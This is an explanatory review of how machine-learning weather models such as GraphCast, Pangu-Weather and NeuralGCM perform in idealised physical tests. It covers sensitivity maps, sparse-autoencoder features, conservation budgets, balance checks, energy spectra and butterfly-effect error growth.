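AI models differ in how realistically they respond to disturbances. An Indiana University master's thesis, *Results from Idealized Testing of Machine Learning Atmosphere Models* (2026), repeated and extended the tests on several popular models. All of them moved towards geostrophic balance when given an upper-level low without its wind, which is also the result that is hardest to explain as pattern-matching. In the tests of wave growth, however, most produced at least one physically unrealistic feature, so the realistic waves in Pangu-Weather do not carry over to AI models in general. Results across all the tests ranged from "qualitatively correct" to "physically implausible".

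Hybrid models can also have some of these problems. According to Eos' *Machine learning could enhance earth system modeling*, Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that the hybrid NeuralGCM behaved much like conventional models in idealised experiments, but with some limitations, for example in the strength of its cyclones.

Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, disturbed the forecasts in another way by adapting a 1969 experiment. In the original, the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues fed correct temperatures into an equation solver to see whether its winds would correct themselves. Physically, the winds should do so, because hydrostatic and geostrophic balance together tie wind to temperature.

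Diggikar and colleagues ran four models freely for 30 days, until the forecasts no longer matched the real weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced the temperature with the reanalysis value every six hours and let the models predict the other variables. The models were GraphCast, Nvidia's FourCastNet V2 (which uses spherical Fourier neural operators), Microsoft's Aurora, and Prithvi WxC, from IBM and NASA. The table shows how much each model's errors at 500 hPa fell compared with its free run, with negative values meaning that the errors grew.

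| Model | Height, 2–60°N | West–east wind, 2°N | West–east wind, 14–60°N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 66% to 82% | 52% | 33% at 60°N, its lowest |
| Prithvi WxC | 41% to 68% | 31% | 44% to 52% |
| FourCastNet V2 | 19% to 40% | 6% | 23% to 35% |
| GraphCast | −162% to 5% | −9% | −11% to 15% |

Diggikar and colleagues are too generous in reading the improvements as evidence that the networks have internalised the physical links. Certain winds go with certain temperatures on nearly every map in the archive, so a network that had learned only this static relationship would also improve its winds when someone corrected its temperatures. The tropical figures are more interesting because geostrophic balance fails near the equator and so cannot link winds to temperatures there. Charney's solver also recovered tropical winds, but only from very accurate temperatures.

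A lack of physics may not be the only cause of GraphCast's poor result. Its developers trained it on rollouts of up to three days, and the errors in its free run grew after day 40 of this experiment. When Diggikar and colleagues inserted temperatures at all 37 of its levels, the forecast became unstable, producing winds of almost 1,900 m/s near the South Pole. Leaving out the 11 highest levels prevented this. They suspect a weakness in how GraphCast handles the pole, where many grid points share one location, but have not established the cause.

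GraphCast also differed from the other models in *Intraseasonal Equatorial Kelvin and Rossby Waves in Modern AI-ML Models* (2025), a study of slow tropical waves. Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and Aurora correctly placed the converging and diverging air relative to the swirling winds of a Rossby wave, but GraphCast placed it poorly.

### Tracing a forecast back to its starting state

Instead of choosing a disturbance and watching its effect, one can choose a feature of the forecast and calculate which changes to the starting state would affect it most. Forecasters have long done this with adjoint models, which run a simplified version of an NWP model's equations backwards. These assume that a small change grows in proportion to its size, so they work for only a few days ahead. For a neural network, the method used to train it gives the answer directly. If K is some quantity in a 36-hour forecast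 made of six steps, then

∂K/∂x₀ = (∂K/∂x₆)·(∂x₆/∂x₅)· … ·(∂x₁/∂x₀)

The result is a set of maps, one for each input variable, that show where a small increase would raise or lower K.

*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) presents such maps for Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. The team used a model built on spherical Fourier neural operators and defined K as the energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay. They compared their maps with those from a 2014 study of the same storm, which used a physics-based adjoint model.

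The two sets of maps were very similar. In both, the storm's strength depended on a narrow filament of moist air west of Portugal, inside an atmospheric river (a long band of moisture from the tropics). Adding moisture to the filament and removing it on either side strengthened the winds 36 hours later. Both sets had the same S-shaped pattern for the north–south wind. For longer forecasts, the network's sensitive regions lay further west, as expected where weather travels east. Rasp and Thuerey's earlier network had sometimes linked London's temperature to conditions near Hawaii, but that network forecast three days ahead in a single step.

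Baño-Medina and colleagues then changed the starting state following the maps, by no more than about 1 m/s in wind and 1 K in temperature, which is within the usual error of an analysis. The wind energy in the storm, which exceeded 200 m²/s², rose by up to 70 m²/s². Reversing the signs of the changes lowered it by a similar amount. Making the same changes 20° further west hardly affected the forecast. Errors much smaller than these grow differently in AI models than in NWP.

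Some of the learned sensitivities were not physical. The maps showed conditions high in the atmosphere influencing the low-level wind, and Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason for this. The network also depended very heavily on geopotential, both in this case and in two typhoons. An adjoint model has no such dependence because it derives geopotential from other variables. When the altered starting state strengthened the winds, surface pressure changed less than in the physics-based model, which suggests that the network links its variables too loosely. These results fit the worry that a network could depend too much on geopotential and too little on other variables.

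Xynthia was in the training data, so the network might have memorised the storm. Baño-Medina and colleagues argue that its effect on the network was negligible because it made up only 0.01% of the samples. A better answer is that the sensitivity maps describe what would have happened in slightly different storms, which the network could not have memorised because they never occurred. The bigger limitation is that the two models' maps were compared by eye. The models also used different starting data, grids and variables, so it is unknown how closely their sensitivities would agree under matched conditions.

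In *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, Vonich and Hakim (2024) used the same gradients to search for a better starting state. They ran a ten-day GraphCast forecast, calculated how each input affected the error, adjusted the inputs slightly and repeated the process. The ten-day forecast error for the June 2021 heatwave fell by more than 90%. The adjusted state also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, which suggests that the adjustment did not merely exploit faults specific to GraphCast. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports that Vonich and Hakim later found systematic corrections to ERA5 that reduced ten-day errors by 86%.

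Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, cast doubt on the conclusion that the adjusted state is closer to the truth and that GraphCast handles it correctly for ten days. They ran eight AI models from adjusted states for the heatwave, including Vonich and Hakim's, and forecast accuracy varied widely. They also ran ensembles of 1,000 forecasts with NeuralGCM and found that many different starting states led to an accurate long-term forecast. An adjustment may therefore improve a forecast because its error happens to cancel the model's own.

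GraphCast's starting state contains more than 200 million numbers, so such cancellation could occur in many ways. The heatwave result shows how strongly the forecast depends on its inputs, but it is much weaker evidence than the Xynthia maps on whether that dependence is physical, because Vonich and Hakim had no adjoint model that could cover ten days.

### Features inside GraphCast

GraphCast represents the atmosphere internally at 40,962 points on a mesh around the globe. Each of its 16 layers updates the state of every point, which is a list of 512 numbers, often called neurons. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each may respond to several unrelated things.

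MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, borrowed a method from research on language models. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites each list v as a combination of patterns:

v ≈ Wα + b, with at most 32 non-zero entries in α

The columns of W are 4,096 patterns, called features, and α gives the strength of each. Only 32 can be active at a point, so each feature has to account for a lot of the data. MacMillan and Ouellette trained the autoencoder without labels on 2.39 billion lists taken from GraphCast's eighth layer as it processed 40 years of ERA5. They then looked for features that matched known weather.

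One feature was active mainly in tropical cyclones. To measure the match they used F1, which combines the share of cyclone points that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. For a set A of detected points and a set M of true cyclone points,

F1 = 2|A ∩ M| / (|A| + |M|)

The cyclone feature had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. A detector would score 0.5 if a cyclone covered four mesh points and it marked four, two of them correctly. The gap is large, but when events are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce a low F1. About one mesh point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, so a detector that finds every cyclone point but wrongly marks 1% of the others scores 0.02.

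Two other features followed the seasonal growth and retreat of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from other variables, but they stress that they have shown only a correlation. GraphCast receives the time of year, and sea ice follows the seasons closely, so a feature that represents "winter near the pole" might follow nearly the same pattern. Checking the features in years with unusually little ice would be a better test.

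As a control, they trained another autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features also showed daily and seasonal cycles, so these cycles partly reflect the input data and are poor evidence of learning. But in a qualitative comparison, the random network's features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained network's features followed weather much more closely.

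Some of the trained network's features were unrelated to weather. Their activity followed the pattern of GraphCast's mesh, in which only some points have long-range connections. The laws of motion are the same at every mesh point, so a network that had learned them cleanly would need few such features. MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether these features harm the forecasts.

### Position, pressure and the next six hours

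An autoencoder retrained from a different random start can find different features, so a single cyclone feature might be an artifact of one training run. To check this, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, used five independently trained autoencoders at each of GraphCast's 16 layers. They compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, after GraphCast's training period.

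In the eighth layer, the best feature in each of the five autoencoders had a median F1 between 0.35 and 0.51. The features differed between autoencoders, but all five divided the information about a cyclone in a similar way. Several features matched its position, and some of these also matched the shape of its pressure field. In the autoencoder examined most closely, intensity was spread over the equivalent of about 700 features, compared with about 18 for position. GraphCast therefore does not seem to hold everything about a cyclone in a single internal quantity.

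Liu and colleagues also compared each layer's best feature with the cyclone's position at the input time and six hours later, the time GraphCast predicts. The features matched the earlier position at least as well as the later one up to the seventh layer, and matched the later position better from the eighth layer on. For the shape of the pressure field, this change came one layer later.

Because the cyclone feature moves ahead of the storm, it can't be just a copy of the wind and pressure that reveal the cyclone in GraphCast's input. This answers one version of the objection from correlation. However, the last layers must contain the forecast in some form, because the output comes from them. The result shows roughly where in the network the storm moves, but not whether the network moves it by anything like the equations of motion. Liu and colleagues say that their findings "establish correspondence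 rather than use".

Related work supports the same conclusion and has the same limit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026) found, in a few preliminary cases, combinations of GraphCast's neurons that follow mid-latitude troughs and near-surface humidity. In workshop slides, Craig tested whether GraphCast and Aurora treat the same weather situations as similar. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, they scored about 0.8 at a tropical location and 0.5 at a mid-latitude one in winter, well above the 0.06 to 0.22 typical when language models are compared with image models. The two networks appear to have learned similar descriptions of the atmosphere despite their different designs, although both were trained largely on ERA5.

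### Turning the cyclone feature up and down

To find out whether GraphCast uses the cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette changed the feature's strength during a forecast. The forecast started on 28 August 2021, as Hurricane Ida began to intensify rapidly, and ran for 40 six-hour steps. At every step they multiplied the feature's strength in the eighth layer by 1 + γ and changed nothing else, trying values of γ from −0.5 to +0.5.

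Larger values of γ produced a stronger storm, with faster winds and lower central pressure. Ida kept roughly its usual path and weakened over land at all but the largest value, and the other cyclones tested responded similarly. The feature therefore affects the forecast and isn't merely correlated with it.

They also checked whether the altered storms were physically possible. In a cyclone, the inward push of the pressure field roughly balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

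g·∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f·v

Here Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the eye and v the speed of the wind around it. At 50 km from the eye and 28°N, a wind of 50 m/s requires the surface to slope by about 5.5 m per kilometre, and a wind of 55 m/s requires about 6.6 m. A 10% increase in wind thus needs a slope 20% steeper, so a network that scaled up everything about the storm by the same factor would get this wrong. For moderate values of γ, wind and slope in GraphCast's altered storms stayed close to the required relationship. Hydrostatic balance and the conservation of air also held about as well as before. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes storms in unaltered forecasts from Pangu-Weather and Aurora that departed notably from this balance near the centre.

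MacMillan and Ouellette themselves raise a different explanation. Language models can show "self-repair", in which later layers compensate for a change made in an earlier one. GraphCast's last eight layers may similarly turn almost any moderate change into a plausible storm, because they were trained to produce fields that are consistent with each other. The experiment would then be weak evidence of what the cyclone feature itself represents, but it would still show that the network as a whole keeps wind and height consistent in storms that never happened, which is the behaviour that matters for a forecast.

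GraphCast no longer corrects the disturbance when it is strong enough. With γ at +0.5, Ida kept intensifying until it reached an unphysical strength. A stronger storm activates the feature more, and multiplying that larger value by 1.5 at every step strengthens the storm again. In the real atmosphere, friction and the limited supply of heat from the ocean eventually stop a hurricane from growing. Any limit GraphCast has learned was too weak to stop this feedback.

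## Do the forecasts respect physical balances and budgets?

Up to a point, GraphCast kept wind and pressure consistent even in hurricanes that researchers had artificially strengthened. Researchers can run similar checks on ordinary forecasts by adding up the air, water and energy in the forecast atmosphere, comparing the forecast wind with the wind calculated from the height field, and measuring how much of the wind's energy lies at each length scale.

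### Smooth maps and weak vertical motion

*On Some Limitations of Current Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Bonavita, 2024) made the first systematic criticism of this kind, covering Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and GraphCast. Its preprint, *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023), examines only Pangu-Weather, but in detail.

The main tool for finding lost detail is the kinetic energy spectrum. It splits the wind into the same wave patterns that spherical Fourier neural operators use, and adds up the energy at each scale:

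E(k) = ½ Σ (|û(k,m)|² + |v̂(k,m)|²), summed over m

Here û and v̂ are the amounts of each pattern in the eastward and northward wind, and the wavelength is roughly 40,000 km divided by k. Bonavita used similar spectra of wind speed and temperature. The spectra of ECMWF's forecasts barely changed from day to day and matched ERA5 down to wavelengths of about 200 km. Pangu-Weather's forecasts had too little energy at wavelengths below 500–700 km, although the model's grid points are only about 28 km apart. Most of the loss happened in the first 24 hours.

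Training on average error encourages this kind of blur, but Pangu-Weather's forecasts did not behave simply like an average of the possible outcomes. Over the first day, the mean of ECMWF's ensemble kept nearly all its small-scale energy, while Pangu-Weather lost much of its own. By day five, the ensemble mean had lost more energy than Pangu-Weather at the scale of large weather systems.

Bonavita also calculated two ratios:

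r_geo = ⟨|V − V_g|⟩ / ⟨|V_g|⟩  and  r_div = ⟨|δ|⟩ / ⟨|ζ|⟩

V is the forecast wind, V_g the geostrophic wind calculated from the heights, δ the divergence and ζ the vorticity (the local rotation of the air). The brackets mean an average over the map, excluding the tropics for r_geo. Both ratios were lower in Pangu-Weather than in ERA5 and kept falling during the forecast, while in ECMWF's model they stayed nearly constant.

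Bonavita concluded that Pangu-Weather's winds and heights become increasingly inconsistent with each other. However, a low r_geo means that the wind is closer to geostrophic balance than in the real atmosphere. The forecast lacks the small departures from balance that produce much of the weather. Where air converges near the ground it has to rise, and rising air makes cloud and rain. Conservation of air gives the vertical motion:

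ω(p) = ω(p_s) − ∫ δ dp, from the surface pressure p_s to p

Here ω is the rate at which the pressure of a moving parcel of air changes, so it is negative for rising air. If the air between 1000 and 500 hPa converges at 10⁻⁵ per second, it rises at about 7 cm/s at the top of that layer. Over the oceans, vertical motion in Pangu-Weather was about 40% weaker than in forecasts from the model behind ERA5, averaged over only a few days in September 2023. Five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather predicted a central pressure of 986 hPa for Typhoon Doksuri. ECMWF's model predicted 957 hPa, and the actual value was 944 hPa.

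Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, calculated the same two ratios for GraphCast, Aurora and the smaller model ArchesWeather. Most of the differences from ERA5 disappeared after they smoothed it to match each model's energy at every wavelength. The low ratios therefore seem to be mainly another effect of blur, because divergence and departures from geostrophic balance are concentrated at small scales. But the study used single-step forecasts of 6 or 24 hours, so it doesn't show whether blur also explains why Pangu-Weather's ratios continued to fall.

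Beylich and colleagues also converted the networks' intermediate layers into weather maps. At wavelengths above about 2,000 km, the wind was mostly close to balance from the first layer onward. At smaller scales, both ratios fell by about 30% as the data passed through the layers.

### What later models fixed

Developers have largely solved the loss of small-scale energy, mostly by changing how they train the models. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that changed only GraphCast's loss function, so that it no longer rewarded weak waves. The finest scale that GraphCast represented well improved from 1,250 km to 160 km.

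Probabilistic models also avoid most of the blur. In *MAUSAM* (2025), an evaluation of AI models during the South Asian monsoon, GenCast's kinetic energy spectrum was nearly identical to ERA5's, while almost all the other models had too little energy even in short forecasts. FourCastNet 3 calculates CRPS for each wave pattern as well as each place (*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, 2026). Its developers report in *FourCastNet 3* that the model's spectra showed no visible decline over 30 days. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found similar results in forecasts of tropical cyclones from 2021 to 2023, although GenCast had slightly less energy than ERA5 at the smallest scales.

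A correct energy spectrum shows only that each scale has the right amount of energy. The waves may still be in the wrong places, the winds may be inconsistent with the geopotential heights, and energy may not move between scales as it does in the atmosphere.

### Adding up the air, water and energy

Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, brought nine such checks together in one public tool. They applied it to ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020 by four learned models and ECMWF's high-resolution physical model. Three of the checks are budgets:

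- Dry air: M_d = Σ A·(p_s/g − W)
- Water: M_w = Σ A·W
- Energy: E = (1/g) Σ A·∫ (c_p·T + Φ_s + L·q + ½|V|²) dp

The sums run over all grid cells, each with area A. Surface pressure p_s divided by gravity gives the mass of the air above a square metre, and W is the mass of water vapour in that air. The four terms in the energy budget are heat, the potential energy due to the height of the ground, the latent heat in water vapour (q is the humidity), and the kinetic energy of the wind.

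Kasteleyn and colleagues fitted a straight line to each total over the forecast and expressed its slope as a percentage of the starting value per day. The total for dry air should stay constant, but the totals for water and energy change through evaporation, rain and radiation, so for those two the team subtracted ERA5's trend over the same days.

Two further checks compare forecasts with the balances. The geostrophic check is the RMSE between the forecast wind and the geostrophic wind, leaving out latitudes within 10° of the equator. The hydrostatic check is the RMSE of

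ε = |(Φ₅₀₀ − Φ₈₅₀) − R·T_v·ln(850/500)|

where Φ is geopotential and T_v is the layer's mean temperature, adjusted for moisture. Since the real atmosphere isn't perfectly balanced, the tool subtracts ERA5's value from both. A positive result means less balance than in ERA5, and a negative one means more.

The tool reports the spectrum's effective resolution, which is the wavelength at which a model's energy drops below half of ERA5's and stays there for five consecutive values of k. The table shows the results for ten-day forecasts. FuXi has no budget figures because the archive lacks its humidity data.

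| Measure | ECMWF model | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry air (% per day) | +0.0003 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | −0.0001 | – |
| Water (% per day) | −0.10 | −0.27 | +0.18 | +0.02 | – |
| Energy (% per day) | −0.010 | −0.018 | −0.002 | +0.003 | – |
| Effective resolution (km) | 112 | 505 | 1,127 | 315 | 3,128 |
| Geostrophic excess (m/s) | +0.2 | +1.8 | +2.1 | −0.5 | +28.8 |
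| Hydrostatic excess (m²/s²) | −2 | −12 | −19 | −12 | −34 |

GraphCast loses dry air and creates water, and Pangu-Weather dries the atmosphere by almost 3% in ten days. ECMWF's model also loses about 1% of its water and loses energy faster than GraphCast does.

NeuralGCM has the best budgets overall, but the comparison favours it. The archive contains no surface pressure for NeuralGCM, so Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's. The dry-air figure is therefore weak evidence of whether the model itself conserves air. The energy figure has the same weakness, because a model that lost air would also lose energy. The water figure is more informative because it depends mostly on NeuralGCM's own humidity.

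Kasteleyn and colleagues tested the substitution by using the reference pressure for ECMWF's model too, and the model's ten-day drifts hardly changed. But that model already conserves dry air almost perfectly, so the test could not show whether using the reference pressure would hide a drift in a model that doesn't. Baxter and colleagues ran their long NeuralGCM simulations with a version that holds average surface pressure fixed, which suggests that the original version needed this constraint.

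### Too little balance, and too much

Pangu-Weather appears closer to geostrophic balance than ERA5 in Bonavita's ratio but further from it in the table. This is probably because blur in its forecasts removes real departures from balance, while noise in its height field creates false ones. The geostrophic wind depends on height differences between neighbouring points, so it magnifies noise. An error of 1 m in the height difference between points 28 km apart adds a false wind of about 3 m/s at 45° latitude and 14 m/s at 10°. Kasteleyn and colleagues square the departures and include latitudes down to 10°, so noise affects their measure more than Bonavita's.

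Several case studies found this noise. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023) examined Storm Ciarán, which struck north-western Europe that November, and found that rough height fields from several AI models gave noisy geostrophic winds. Even after smoothing, the strongest forecast winds were weaker than in NWP models. In *FastNet* (2025), the noise formed a honeycomb pattern, which weakened when the developers also trained the model on differences between neighbouring points. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) reports unrealistically large departures from balance during storm Poly in a model with a finer grid over one region. Smoothing reduced these departures to near those in NWP forecasts.

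Noise may also explain FuXi's enormous geostrophic excess. FuXi loses energy at medium scales but has too much at the smallest ones, where Kasteleyn and colleagues suspect artificial variation between neighboring grid points. Beylich and colleagues smoothed ERA5 to match each model, but Kasteleyn and colleagues did not, so NeuralGCM's slight excess of balance may simply reflect its coarser grid.

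The hydrostatic differences are small. GraphCast's difference of −19 m²/s² corresponds to an error of about 0.13 K in the layer's mean temperature. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute these negative values to blur, and ERA5's imbalance mainly to interpolation between levels and to data assimilation.

### Good spectra with poor balances

Garg and colleagues combined four balance checks into one score and applied it to ten AI models, using forecasts of up to 15 days from 30 starting dates. Each check produces a measure of imbalance R:

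- Geostrophic: √(⟨|V − V_g|²⟩ / ⟨|V|²⟩)
- Divergence: ⟨δ²⟩ / ⟨ζ²⟩
- Thermal wind: the mismatch between the change in wind from 850 to 500 hPa and the change that horizontal temperature differences imply
- Hydrostatic: the mismatch between a layer's thickness and its temperature

The composite score is the average of the four values

max(0, 1 − R/R_max)

where R_max marks severe imbalance. A perfectly balanced atmosphere would score 1, but ERA5 scores only about 0.55, because jet streams, fronts and storms constantly disturb the balances.

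Atlas, Nvidia's diffusion model, preserved its spectrum well, but its score fell to about 0.40 by day 15. Pangu-Weather lost small-scale energy, but its score stayed near 0.63. Garg and colleagues attribute Atlas's result to its training, which doesn't enforce relationships between variables. That can't be the whole explanation, because a diffusion model that learns all the variables together should learn those relationships too. Errors that build up over repeated steps probably contribute. The ensemble version of AIFS also had a good spectrum but scored only about 0.11 on divergence at day five. Garg and colleagues suspect this is due to the random noise the model uses to make its ensemble members differ.

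The four separate checks are more useful than the composite score, which is easy to misread because higher isn't always better. Garg and colleagues warn that a score well above ERA5's would indicate too much balance, but they also present Pangu-Weather's 0.63 as a strength. FuXi's score fell from 0.61 on day one to 0.34 on day 15, so it matched ERA5's at some point in between, though not because its forecasts had become more realistic. Garg and colleagues also defend weighting the four checks equally, but their evidence doesn't settle the matter because their test varied the weight of the whole balance score within a larger ranking, not the weights of the individual checks.

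### An imperfect yardstick

These comparisons treat ERA5 as the true atmosphere, but ERA5's own budgets don't close, because observations keep correcting the model behind it. A model could therefore drift relative to ERA5 even if it conserved everything perfectly, and would show no drift if it copied ERA5's artificial trends.

Kasteleyn and colleagues repeated the tests with ECMWF's operational analysis as the reference instead of ERA5, and the ten-day budget drifts barely changed. Pangu-Weather still lost 0.27% of its water per day and ECMWF's model still lost 0.10%, so neither drift is due only to ERA5. They attribute the drift in ECMWF's model to the fact that ECMWF optimises it for accurate forecasts over days, not for closed budgets over years.

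The choice of reference mattered more for the spectrum. Kasteleyn and colleagues measured the overall mismatch as

√( mean of (log E_model(k) − log E_ref(k))² )

On day ten, the spectral mismatch for ECMWF's model was 0.67 against ERA5 but only 0.15 against the operational analysis, which contains more small-scale energy. GraphCast's mismatch was 2.4 against ERA5 and 3.0 against the operational analysis. A network that reproduced ERA5's spectrum perfectly would therefore still be smoother than the operational analysis, which is ECMWF's best current estimate of the atmosphere. In 2025, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* also found less small-scale energy in ERA5 than in the operational analysis, and the version of GenCast in operational use stayed close to the latter.

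The ranking also depends on the threshold used to define effective resolution. If the threshold is 90% of ERA5's energy instead of half, NeuralGCM's effective resolution on day ten is about 2,500 km, worse than Pangu-Weather's 1,670 km.

### Ten days or ten years

Over ten days, the budget errors are small compared with ordinary forecast errors. GraphCast's loss of dry air reduces surface pressure by about 0.3 hPa, enough to lower the pressure surfaces by 2 or 3 m. At day ten, the AI models that Garg and colleagues tested had typical errors of 65–89 m in 500 hPa height.

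Kasteleyn and colleagues also checked whether Pangu-Weather's forecasts were less accurate when their dry air, water or energy drifted more. Each drift explained at most 7% of the variation in RMSE between forecasts. The drifts could still reduce accuracy, because a drift that is similar in every forecast could make all of them worse without explaining the differences between them. Aich, Fürst and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *WIND* by steering a diffusion model's forecasts towards the correct mass of dry air. The model's CRPS over 14 days hardly changed. However, they tested only dry air, which drifts much less than water in the models above.

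A model can have severe faults that barely affect its RMSE. In the tests by Garg and colleagues, FuXi and FengWu, another data-driven model, were among the three most accurate models for 500 hPa height at most forecast lengths. Yet the total kinetic energy of their winds changed by roughly a factor of two over 15 days. The score for 500 hPa height depends mostly on large weather systems, which a model can place correctly even when it gets smaller scales wrong.

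The faults matter to some users within days. Forecasters who estimate rain from rising air, or who need to know the strongest winds in a storm, depend on the small departures from balance that blurring removes. A 1% budget error spread over the globe matters much less to them.

Drifts matter more in longer runs because they can accumulate. If the ten-day trends continued for six weeks, Pangu-Weather's atmosphere would lose about 11% of its water and GraphCast's would gain about 8%. The rates may change, though. GraphCast's gain was already slower over ten days than over the first five, while Pangu-Weather's loss was slightly faster.

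Conserving energy matters most for climate simulations. By a rough calculation, Pangu-Weather's drift is equivalent to losing about 5 watts per square metre, more than the roughly 4 watts that doubling carbon dioxide would add. ECMWF's model loses about 3 watts by the same calculation, so models that solve physical equations can also need correction before they are run for decades.

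## How errors grow and energy moves between scales

An energy budget can close even if the energy is at the wrong scales or moves between them in the wrong direction. Errors also move between scales. In simulations that solve the physical equations, a tiny error in a few thunderstorms spreads to larger and larger weather systems and ruins the global forecast after about two weeks. Learned models mostly lack the early part of this process, and some researchers think this is one reason they forecast so well.

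### Chaos and the butterfly effect

People often use "butterfly effect" to mean any strong sensitivity to small changes, but many meteorologists reserve it for an effect that ordinary chaos does not produce.

In a simple chaotic system, a small error ε grows at a fixed rate λ until it reaches a size E at which the forecast is useless. The forecast therefore lasts for

T = (1/λ)·ln(E/ε)

If errors double every day, cutting the initial error to a tenth extends the forecast by 3.3 days. Each further cut to a tenth would add another 3.3 days, so with good enough observations, one could forecast as far ahead as one liked.

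Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere is different because it contains motions of many sizes, and the small ones change fastest. An error in the smallest eddies spoils them quickly, then spreads to eddies twice as large, which takes a little longer, and so on upwards. Suppose that the last step, to the largest weather systems, takes five days, and that each earlier step takes 60% as long as the one after it. The total is

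5 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 12.5 days

however small the eddies in which the error began. (The numbers are only illustrative.) Better observations push the first error down to smaller scales, where it grows faster, so they gain less and less time. Lorenz's own estimate was that even the largest scales become unpredictable after about two weeks.

Physics-based models show the same behaviour. In *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, Judt (2018) compared nearly identical simulations on a global 4 km grid and tracked how the differences between them spread from the scale of storms to the whole globe. The growth usually has three stages. Tiny differences first grow very rapidly where moist air is rising, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in the two simulations no longer match. Gravity waves and the outflow from storm tops then carry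 the differences elsewhere, and the differences adjust towards geostrophic balance. Finally, they grow with the large weather systems, but much more slowly.

To measure this, researchers calculate the difference kinetic energy (DKE) of an ensemble:

DKE = var(u) + var(v)

Here u and v are the eastward and northward winds, and the variance is taken across the ensemble members. Because variance depends on the square of the wind differences, differences ten times larger give a DKE a hundred times larger.

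### A perturbation of a tenth of a percent

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, first tried this on Pangu-Weather. They shrank realistic errors in ECMWF's analysis to 0.1% of their normal size and compared how they grew in Pangu-Weather and in ICON, a German NWP model. Pangu-Weather showed none of the fast early growth seen in ICON, but the two models largely agreed when the errors were of normal size.

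Three years later, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig extended the test to five more models: Aurora, FourCastNet V2, GraphCast, GenCast and the hybrid NeuralGCM. Each model made five forecasts from 26 June 2021, when strong storms occurred over North America. ICON ran on grids of 2.5, 20, 40 and 80 km, and only the 2.5 km grid represents storms directly.

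In the 2.5 km version, DKE rose about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. Wind differences therefore grew about 300-fold, from a thousandth of the normal analysis error to roughly a third of it. After two days, the growth had slowed to one doubling a day. No AI model reproduced this sequence, and some models' results depended on the type of computer chip.

| Test | ICON | Pangu-Weather and Aurora; FourCastNet V2 and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors | GraphCast and GenCast; FourCastNet V2 and NeuralGCM on graphics processors |
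|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the first 12 hours | Very fast | Slow, or a slight decrease | Faster, but by widely varying amounts |
| Where differences grow | Where it rains | Much as in an ordinary ensemble | Scattered noise |
| Scale with the largest differences after 12 hours | Close to the smallest that the model resolves | Larger than at the start | Smaller than at the start, because of noise |
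| Share of growth due to diverging winds | Over 50% | 30–40% | Under 50%, varying |
| Limit to predictability | 12–13 days | None | 15–17 days in GraphCast and NeuralGCM, unclear in the others |

The fast growth in the last column is an artefact of rounding. AI models normally run on graphics processors, which calculate with reduced precision, and the rounding errors can be larger than the perturbations in this experiment. On ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared from FourCastNet V2 and NeuralGCM, and GraphCast's DKE fell to about a fifth of its value on graphics processors.

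To find the limit to predictability, Selz and Craig used ten sizes of initial error, from 100% down to 0.1%, and ran each forecast for 45 days. They recorded how long DKE took to reach a quarter of its final level. In ICON, reducing the initial error eventually stopped lengthening this time. In the models without numerical noise, each reduction added about as much time as the one before, as in the formula for simple chaos, which taken literally would mean that the weather is predictable without limit.

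ICON's 80 km version has winds about as smooth as those of most of the AI models and uses a parameterisation for storms, yet its errors grew in qualitatively the right way. A smooth forecast or a coarse grid therefore can't fully explain the missing error growth in the AI models. NeuralGCM's failure is more surprising, since it also solves the large-scale equations on a grid of similar size. An obvious difference is that ICON's storm formulas were written by hand, whereas NeuralGCM's network learned whatever corrections reduced the average forecast error.

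Selz and Craig attribute this to the training data. Each analysis contains the full 100% error, a thousand times larger than the perturbations they added. Many true states could be consistent with a given analysis, and a network trained to minimise average error learns to predict the mean of the outcomes that follow from them. That mean barely changes when the input changes by 0.1% of the analysis error.

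This probably does little harm to everyday forecasts for now. Earlier work by Selz and colleagues suggests that the butterfly effect takes over only when initial errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Selz and Craig did not test possible exceptions, such as heavy storms over a continent or a hurricane turning into a mid-latitude storm, from which small errors can spread a long way.

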